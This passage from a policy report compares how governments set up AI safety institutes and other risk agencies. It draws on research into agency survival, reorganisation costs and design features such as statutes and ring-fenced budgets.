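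As far as is publicly known, the Office has used only the first of its three powers. In an open letter, campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urge it to start evaluating models, fining developers and, if necessary, removing models from the market. They add that developers largely report on their own compliance, so the EU needs people who can check claims such as how much computing power a model used.

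Four months without a fine does not by itself show that the AI Office is weak. When the Commission began enforcing its rules for large online platforms in 2023, it opened a case against X within months but fined nobody in the first year. The team enforcing those rules was larger, though, and had long experience with competition cases.

Politics could also slow the Office down. It is part of the Commission, whose leaders have to think about trade as well as AI. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law in July 2026, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened to retaliate. A stand-alone regulator might find it easier to ignore such a threat, but it would have taken even longer to create.

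### Where other governments put their institutes

Other governments mostly used existing organisations instead of building new ones. Japan and South Korea put their institutes in technical agencies, and Singapore gave the job to a university research centre. France's institute, INESIA, is a federation of four public bodies and has no legal existence of its own. India and China spread the work over wider networks of universities and laboratories. Canada's institute is in its industry department and pays for research elsewhere.

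| Country | Start | Host | Resources | Early work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | A few dozen staff | Guides to evaluating and attacking AI systems, September 2024 |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | S$50 million for the host centre, which opened in 2022 | Leading joint tests in several languages |
| South Korea | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | About 30 staff planned | Joint tests with other institutes |
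| Canada | November 2024 | Industry department | C$50 million over five years | Grants for safety research |
| France | January 2025 | Four public bodies, steered by the prime minister's security secretariat and the economy ministry | Member bodies' own staff | Joint tests with other institutes |
| India | January 2025 | The government's IndiaAI Mission, with universities and other partners | Part of a national AI programme of about $1.25 billion | Research projects at partner institutions |
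| China | February 2025 | An association of universities, laboratories and institutes | Members' own staff and money | Research and reports by members |

Japan and Singapore saved time by using existing bodies. Japan's prime minister announced the country's AI institute in December 2023, and it opened about two months later. The body that hosts it already worked on computer security, so testing AI suited its staff, much as looking for asteroids suited NASA's astronomers. Singapore only had to give an existing centre a second title.

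France's design is even cheaper. Its four members, which include the national cybersecurity agency, a computer science institute and a laboratory that tests industrial products, have skills that a new body would take years to develop. But all four have other work, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests that a task shared among several organisations will suffer when each is busy. India and China face the same risk.

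China's association is also a poor guide to how China controls AI. Since 2023, an existing agency, the internet regulator, has required public chatbots to go through a security assessment and registration. It acted before any of the institutes in the table existed, which counts against the claim that existing agencies are slow. But its main concern was political content, and controlling that was already central to its mission.

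South Korea's AI institute has a firmer legal basis than its British and American counterparts because the country's AI law, in effect since January 2026, provides for it. None of the seven institutes has powers like those of the EU AI Office.

Ranking these designs by the table would be a mistake, because the oldest institute in it is less than three years old and the amounts cover different things. Rich countries can also spend more whatever the design, and a government with a leading AI company in its country can more easily get access to unreleased models. Published reports are a poor measure of influence too, because an institute may privately persuade a company to fix a weakness and have nothing to publish, or it may publish guides that nobody follows.

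Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI, using public information up to 31 August 2026. Most were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical evaluation and in checking that companies comply, which suggests that setting up an institution is the easier part. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Zeng heads a Chinese AI safety institute and Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the EU's scientific panel, so both have an interest in better-funded evaluation. However, the EU's own staffing supports their finding.

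### The international network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. India and China were not among them.

Its most practical work has been joint testing. In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, and compared their results. A second exercise, published in 2025, checked whether models' safeguards worked as well in nine other languages, including Swahili and Telugu, as they did in English. A third tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking.

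These exercises were mainly about testing methods. Two institutes can get different scores from the same model because they worded a question or set up the software differently, and a company could then dismiss an unwelcome result as a fault in the test. Smaller institutes learn from larger ones and cover languages that the big AI companies test less. But the network cannot make a developer cooperate.

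In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain and the United States had already removed "safety" from their own institutes' names. The new name accurately describes the members' joint tests, and it probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the network.

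Some governments now want more than a network of testers. Finland, Norway and 20 other countries have called for an international body to monitor AI safety, and Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI.

### Systems already in use

Critics think the institutes are studying the wrong systems. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) argue in *Open Veins of AI Auditing* that these bodies, which have average budgets of $10 million and a few dozen staff, look only at frontier models and their future dangers. Nobody asks them to examine the simpler programs that governments already use to make decisions about people. Both writers work for Eticas, which audits such programs, so they would benefit if governments ordered more audits.

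One of their cases shows what an institute could miss if it tested only for hacking skills or knowledge of biological weapons. A Latin American government used a program to predict which children were at risk, scoring 3.9 million of them from 280 pieces of information. Eticas found that in practice the program detected poverty, and that it often scored children who weren't in its training data. The auditors delivered their report in March 2020, but it was never released.

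The criticism does not fit every institute. The EU AI Office takes complaints about some AI products already on the market and enforces bans on manipulative systems and unfair scoring of people. Galdon Clavell and Magaard acknowledge that Europe and North America also have data protection authorities, courts and other regulators that can examine a harmful program. In many poorer countries those checks are weak or missing, and the pair could find fewer than twenty published audits and assessments there from the past decade.

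Adding audits of welfare software to the institutes' duties might not help much. A team of 30 that had to do these audits as well as test frontier models would probably do less of both, and checking a child protection program takes different skills from attacking a chatbot. Galdon Clavell and Magaard instead want the development banks and foundations that pay for many of these programs to make an independent audit a condition of funding.

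## What the cases share and where they differ

Most governments attached their AI institutes to existing organisations. DARPA, Britain's Vaccine Taskforce and NASA's asteroid office began the same way, so most of the bodies below are not new agencies in the full sense.

| Body | Arrangement | Speed | Staff and budget | Access | Effect on decisions | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA, 1958 | Dedicated unit | First projects six weeks after the directive | About 70 professional staff by mid-1959 | Firms brought it ideas | Helped stop Nike-Zeus | Since 1958, without most of its space work |
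| IPCC, 1988 | Closest to a coordinating task force | 21 months from first session to first report | Tiny secretariat, volunteer authors | Published research | Helped bring about the 1992 treaty | Since 1988, but short of money |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1975 | Stand-alone agency | Could start at once | Inherited its predecessor's regulators | Legal | Missed warnings before Three Mile Island, stricter after | Since 1975 |
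| Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority, 2012 | Close to a stand-alone agency | 18 months after Fukushima | Staff mostly from the old regulator | Legal | Has refused a restart | Since 2012 |
| FBI and CIA before 2001 | Added mandate, with small dedicated units | Slow over a decade | 6% of FBI staff on counterterrorism | Had key facts but did not pass them on | Little | Task grew after 2001 |
| Department of Homeland Security, 2003 | Merged department | 18 months after the attacks | About 180,000 staff, no extra money planned | Varied by agency | Hard to identify | Survives, but its weapons office closed in 2026 |
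| British health department before 2020 | Added mandate, with a small team | 8 of 22 lessons completed in almost four years | Lost staff to Brexit planning | Could not make other ministries act | Little | Kept the task |
| Vaccine Taskforce, 2020 | Dedicated unit | 24 days from proposal to launch | £5.23 billion approved | Through contracts | Earlier vaccine supply | About two years |
| NASA planetary defence, 1998 | Added mandate, dedicated unit from 2016 | Four years from request to programme office | $3.7 million in 2009, $296.7 million in 2024 | Anyone can observe the sky | Found most large asteroids, moved a small one | Since 1998 |
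| UK AI Security Institute, 2023 | Dedicated unit | Tested an unreleased model within a year | Over 100 technical staff | Voluntary | Developers fixed some weaknesses | Three prime ministers, no statute |
| US AI centre, 2023 | Dedicated unit | First access agreements in 2024 | Probably a few dozen staff | Voluntary | Little that outsiders can see | Three names, no permanent director |
| EU AI Office, 2024 | Dedicated unit | 31 months from creation to enforcement | 145 staff | Legal | Information requests, no fines | Powers in statute |

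### Which cases support the claim

The cases support different parts of the claim that existing agencies fail at new catastrophic risks and new agencies succeed. The FBI and CIA before 2001 and Britain's health department before 2020 support the claim that existing agencies fail. ARPA's research on missile defence, the Vaccine Taskforce and Britain's AI institute support the claim that new ones succeed. ARPA comes closest to a fair comparison, because the armed services were working on missile defence at the same time, with plenty of money, but avoided the questions that ARPA studied.

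Three cases count against the claim that existing agencies are slow to take on new catastrophic risks and that new ones do better. NASA, an existing agency, found nearly all the asteroids big enough to cause a global disaster. The Department of Homeland Security's nuclear detection office had its own head and a single task, but its largest project failed. The FBI took on counterterrorism after 2001, once it had a new director, more money and a president who kept asking about it.

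The other cases are mixed. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission was more independent than its predecessor but kept its staff and many of its habits until an accident forced it to change. The American AI centre has good technical staff but little visible influence, and the EU AI Office has too few people to use its strong powers. The IPCC succeeded where another new body, the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, had just failed, so newness cannot explain its success.

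Comparing bodies that had the same arrangement suggests that a senior sponsor also mattered. HSARPA copied ARPA's name and hiring rules but did much worse. Its director reported to an under secretary, while ARPA's reported to the defense secretary. The American and British AI institutes began in the same week, both inside existing departments, and the British one is now far bigger. The head of Britain's AI taskforce reported to the prime minister, and the American institute never had a comparable sponsor.

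Most of the existing agencies that did well took on a new task that resembled their old one, as Wilson's theory of mission would predict. NASA's astronomers already searched the sky, and the Japanese agency that hosts the country's AI institute already worked on computer security. For a minister choosing an agency, the similarity between the tasks is therefore a better test than the agency's age.

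### How often agencies close

A dozen cases cannot show how often agencies fail. Political scientists have studied hundreds of agencies, but mostly to see how long they survive, which is only one of the five measures of success.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, used the government's official manual to trace 426 American federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997. More than half had ended by the end of 1997. Lewis counted an agency as ended if the government abolished it along with all its functions, or changed its name, location and functions together. An agency that only changed its name or moved intact counted as surviving. By these rules, the Vaccine Taskforce has ended, even though other bodies took over its work, while the British and American AI institutes have survived.

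To find out what made closure more likely, Lewis used a Cox model, which compares agencies that have reached the same age. It treats the risk of closure at age t as

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …),

where h₀(t) is a baseline risk that every agency shares, each x is a characteristic such as having been created by statute, and each β measures how much that characteristic matters. For creation by statute β was −0.73. Since exp(−0.73) is about 0.48, an agency created by statute had about half the risk of one created by executive action. A president from a different party than the one in office at the agency's creation raised the risk by about two thirds.

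In a later article on the same agencies, Lewis estimated their chances of lasting fifty years. Agencies that did not have to submit their budgets for normal White House review had about a 60% chance, compared with 20% for others. Agencies whose leaders had fixed terms had a 35% chance, compared with 25% for those whose leaders did not. A rule that one party could not fill all the seats on a board more than doubled the chance. Boards and commissions without such protections were less durable than agencies under a single head.

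The fifty-year figures are projections, because only agencies created in the first two years of the period could have reached that age by 1997. The comparison may also exaggerate the effect of legal protection, since Congress may protect the agencies it already likes. Lewis adjusts for an agency's type of work and for divided government at its creation, but has no measure of how well the agency did its job. The data leave out international bodies and research institutions, so they may be a poor guide to an AI testing centre.

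One of these protections, fixed terms, is now weaker. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled, by six votes to three, that Congress cannot prevent the president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes similar rules at dozens of other commissions as legally precarious, although the Court upheld those for the Federal Reserve's governors on the same day. In Lewis's estimates, fixed terms contributed less to agencies' survival than budget protection did, and they probably contribute even less now.

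### The dangerous years

Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, argue that an agency's risk of being closed should start low, rise as bad news arrives, and fall again for agencies that have avoided such news. In their account, politicians learn whether an agency works mainly from rare events such as scandals and disasters, and they wait for this evidence because closing an agency is expensive and hard to reverse. Political scientists used to assume that the risk was highest just after an agency's creation and fell every year as it gained allies.

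Carpenter and Lewis tested this on 395 of the agencies in the earlier data, 227 of which had closed. One of their models has a parameter that is below 1 if the risk of closure rises and then falls with age, and above 1 if it only falls. They estimated it at 0.74, with a standard error of 0.05. In the models that assume a smooth curve, the risk peaked between the fifth and twelfth years. A looser model, which estimates each year separately, puts the peak at two or five years.

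The rise at the start is less certain than the later fall. In the looser model, the difference between the first year and the fifth is only just significant at the 10% level. The pattern could also have another cause that Carpenter and Lewis could not test, such as agencies becoming more expensive to run as they grow.

Still, the British and American AI institutes are now three years old, and several bodies in the table had their worst trouble at about that age. ARPA lost most of its space work and its direct line to the defense secretary before it was two years old. HSARPA lost most of its research after about three years, and the Vaccine Taskforce closed after about two.

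### British agencies

American results may not carry over to Britain, where a prime minister can create or abolish a department without a statute. The National Audit Office's *Reorganising central government* (2010) counted 25 departments created since 1980, 13 of which no longer existed. The United States, where creating a department requires a statute, created two in the same period and kept both.

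Greasley and Hanretty (2014), in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, studied 723 British public bodies that worked at arm's length from ministers between 1985 and 2008. Regulators were less likely than other bodies to close in any given year. A change of governing party made no difference, unlike in Lewis's American data. O'Leary (2015) also found that political turnover had no significant effect on the coalition government's cuts to public bodies in 2010, but advisory bodies were five times as likely as other types to be listed for abolition or merger. The advisory body on civil emergencies that the Covid inquiry proposed could be vulnerable too, although a statute would give it more protection than most.

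*The Politics of Agency Death* (James and colleagues, 2015) comes closest to directly testing whether new agencies do better. It tracks Britain's executive agencies, which mostly deliver services and have published targets, from 1989 to 2012. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, whether or not those agencies were meeting their targets, and the replacements performed no better. This is strong evidence against replacing an agency just to improve its performance. It is weaker evidence about agencies created for a new danger, because the agencies in the study already had an established job, and nobody had an established job testing AI in 2023.

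### What a reorganisation costs

White and Dunleavy, in *Making and breaking Whitehall departments*, estimate that each wholly new British department costs at least £15 million. The large merger that created the Department for Work and Pensions cost about £175 million. Raising staff from different departments to the same pay can account for most of a merger's cost. A new department takes at least two years to settle and three or more to start producing the benefits ministers expected.

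These figures are rough, because Whitehall keeps few records of what reorganisations cost. The Institute for Government's 2010 study relied partly on 34 interviews with officials and outside experts, who described new departments that opened after a weekend's preparation and one whose team had a single night to prepare. But the National Audit Office found a similar average in a separate survey. It covered 51 reorganisations of departments and other public bodies between 2005 and 2009, which together cost £780 million, or about £15 million each.

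Neither average fully counts lost work. The Institute for Government's *Creating and dismantling government departments* later added it, bringing the cost of a new department to as much as £34 million. Civil Service World's *IfG reveals £15m cost of setting up new departments* attributes £19 million of that to lost productivity. According to Dunton, the estimate assumes that a fifth of the staff lose a fifth of their productivity for ten months. That is about 3% of a department's work for a year, which is modest unless an emergency happens in those months.

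A dedicated unit has a practical advantage over a new department: it costs much less, since it needs no new minister and no merger of pay scales. But reorganising the host department can still disrupt the unit. Andy Burnham broke up the AI Security Institute's department in July 2026, so if the two-year estimate is right, the departments that took over its work may not settle until mid-2028.

### Why the famous cases can mislead

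People study DARPA and the IPCC partly because they lasted. Far fewer have heard of the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases. Lewis gives an example of how overlooking bodies that closed can distort a count. A well-known 1976 study looked at agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973, so it missed every agency created after 1923 and closed before 1973. It found that only 27 of 421 agencies, about 6%, had closed, and it helped convince scholars that agencies rarely close.

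A second difficulty is that governments create new bodies, such as the Vaccine Taskforce, when a danger already has their attention and money. Comparing bodies created in the same crisis can reduce this problem. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) compares 63 federal bodies created during President Franklin Roosevelt's first term, when his party controlled the government throughout.

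Only 16 of the 63 bodies still existed in 2007, and just over half had lasted no more than 12 years. Bodies outside any existing agency lasted 36 years on average, compared with 23 for those inside one. Those created by law lasted an average of 37 years, compared with 23 for the rest. The crisis cannot explain these gaps, since all 63 bodies shared it. But some handled emergency relief and probably closed because the emergency ended. Boin and colleagues also found that the effects of design changed as the bodies aged, and concluded that the ability to adapt matters as much as a clever initial design.

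Finally, much of the praise for new bodies comes from people who founded or ran them. The best account of the Vaccine Taskforce is by the official who built its first version, and the early measure of the British AI team's expertise was its own count of its members' years of experience. British departments rarely produce better evidence. The National Audit Office found that none of them had set measures to track the benefits of a reorganisation, so they could not show that it had been worth the cost. Outside auditors were much harsher about the American radiation portals than the office that bought them was, though auditors look for faults and may be too harsh.

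### What each design feature contributes

A powerful sponsor makes the most difference to how quickly a new body gets going. The Vaccine Taskforce is the clearest case, since the prime minister's adviser, the Treasury and the head of the civil service all agreed to it within about a day. Sponsors do much less to help a body last, because they leave office or lose interest. NASA's asteroid programme did without a powerful sponsor, but it waited more than a decade for substantial funding.

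A ring-fenced budget helps with both. The Vaccine Taskforce did not have to ask for money one vaccine at a time, and NASA's asteroid telescope kept its funding in 2025 when the White House proposed deep cuts to the rest of planetary science. James and colleagues also found that British agencies were somewhat safer if they depended less on money voted by Parliament. The IPCC is a counterexample, because its trust fund is ring-fenced but no government has to pay into it.

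Freedom in hiring and pay matters most when the necessary experts work in industry. ARPA got its first scientists by putting them on a non-profit's payroll, while the EU AI Office, which follows the Commission's normal rules, left its lead scientific post empty for well over a year. This freedom does not guarantee success, since HSARPA had it too and still failed. It can also make a body less durable, because people on short loans soon leave, as many of the Vaccine Taskforce's specialists did.

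Britain provides the best evidence that having a single mission helps an agency. The health department moved staff from pandemic planning to Brexit, but no minister could have reassigned the Vaccine Taskforce's staff in the same way without stopping its work. The CIA's bin Laden unit is a counterexample because it had only one task but depended on others to act on what it learned. A single mission is also a weakness once the danger seems to have passed. DARPA may have lasted because it could give up its space work and move on to something else.

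The Atomic Energy Commission's treatment of safety research is the strongest argument for keeping a safety body separate from the agency that promotes the industry. But separation did not prevent Three Mile Island, and Japan's separate Nuclear Safety Commission did not prevent Fukushima. Separation can also slow a new body down, because the department that promotes an industry usually has the best contacts in it. Britain's AI institute got its early access to models while it was part of such a department.

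Only the EU AI Office can demand information from AI developers, and it did so three weeks after its powers took effect. That was more than five years after the Commission's proposal, and Britain's institute had been testing unreleased models by agreement long before then. Access required by law is more durable than access by agreement, because a company cannot withdraw it when the results are embarrassing. But an agency still has to use its access well, and the main inspector at Three Mile Island did not.

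Of the features that might help an agency last, a basis in statute has the best evidence, because both Lewis's data on hundreds of agencies and individual cases support it. The main counterexample is the Department of Homeland Security's nuclear detection office. Congress wrote it into law in 2006 but let its successor close twenty years later. A statute also does not provide funding, as NASA's experience after 2005 showed, or protect an agency's leaders, as the dismissal of a nuclear commissioner in 2025 showed.

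### Starting quickly or lasting

The features that make a body quick to build often also make it easy to undo. One directive created ARPA within four months of Sputnik, and another moved it down the hierarchy less than two years later. Britain's research agency ARIA has firmer legal protection but took nearly three years to open.

A rough calculation shows how much a delay might matter. In Lewis's data, 251 agencies closed over 6,550 agency-years, or just under 4% a year. Suppose a body without a statute has a 5% chance of closing each year, a statute cuts this to 2.5%, and passing the statute takes three years. The table gives the average number of full years each body would work.

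| How the body starts | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| At once, and never gets a statute | 7.6 | 12.2 |
| After three years, with a statute | 6.3 | 13.6 |
| At once, with a statute after three years | 8.1 | 14.4 |

Over ten years, starting an agency without a statute does better than waiting for one, but over twenty years it does not. Starting at once and passing a statute later does best over both periods. These calculations assume that the statute itself makes an agency more likely to survive, which Lewis's data cannot prove, and that a year of work is equally valuable whenever it happens. If the danger is growing quickly, the early years matter more and waiting for a statute looks worse.

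The combined approach depends on legislators passing a law for a body that already exists, when the issue may no longer seem urgent. Congress did this for the nuclear detection office after about eighteen months. Britain's planned law for its AI institute lapsed, and Congress has not yet passed the bill to write the American centre into law.
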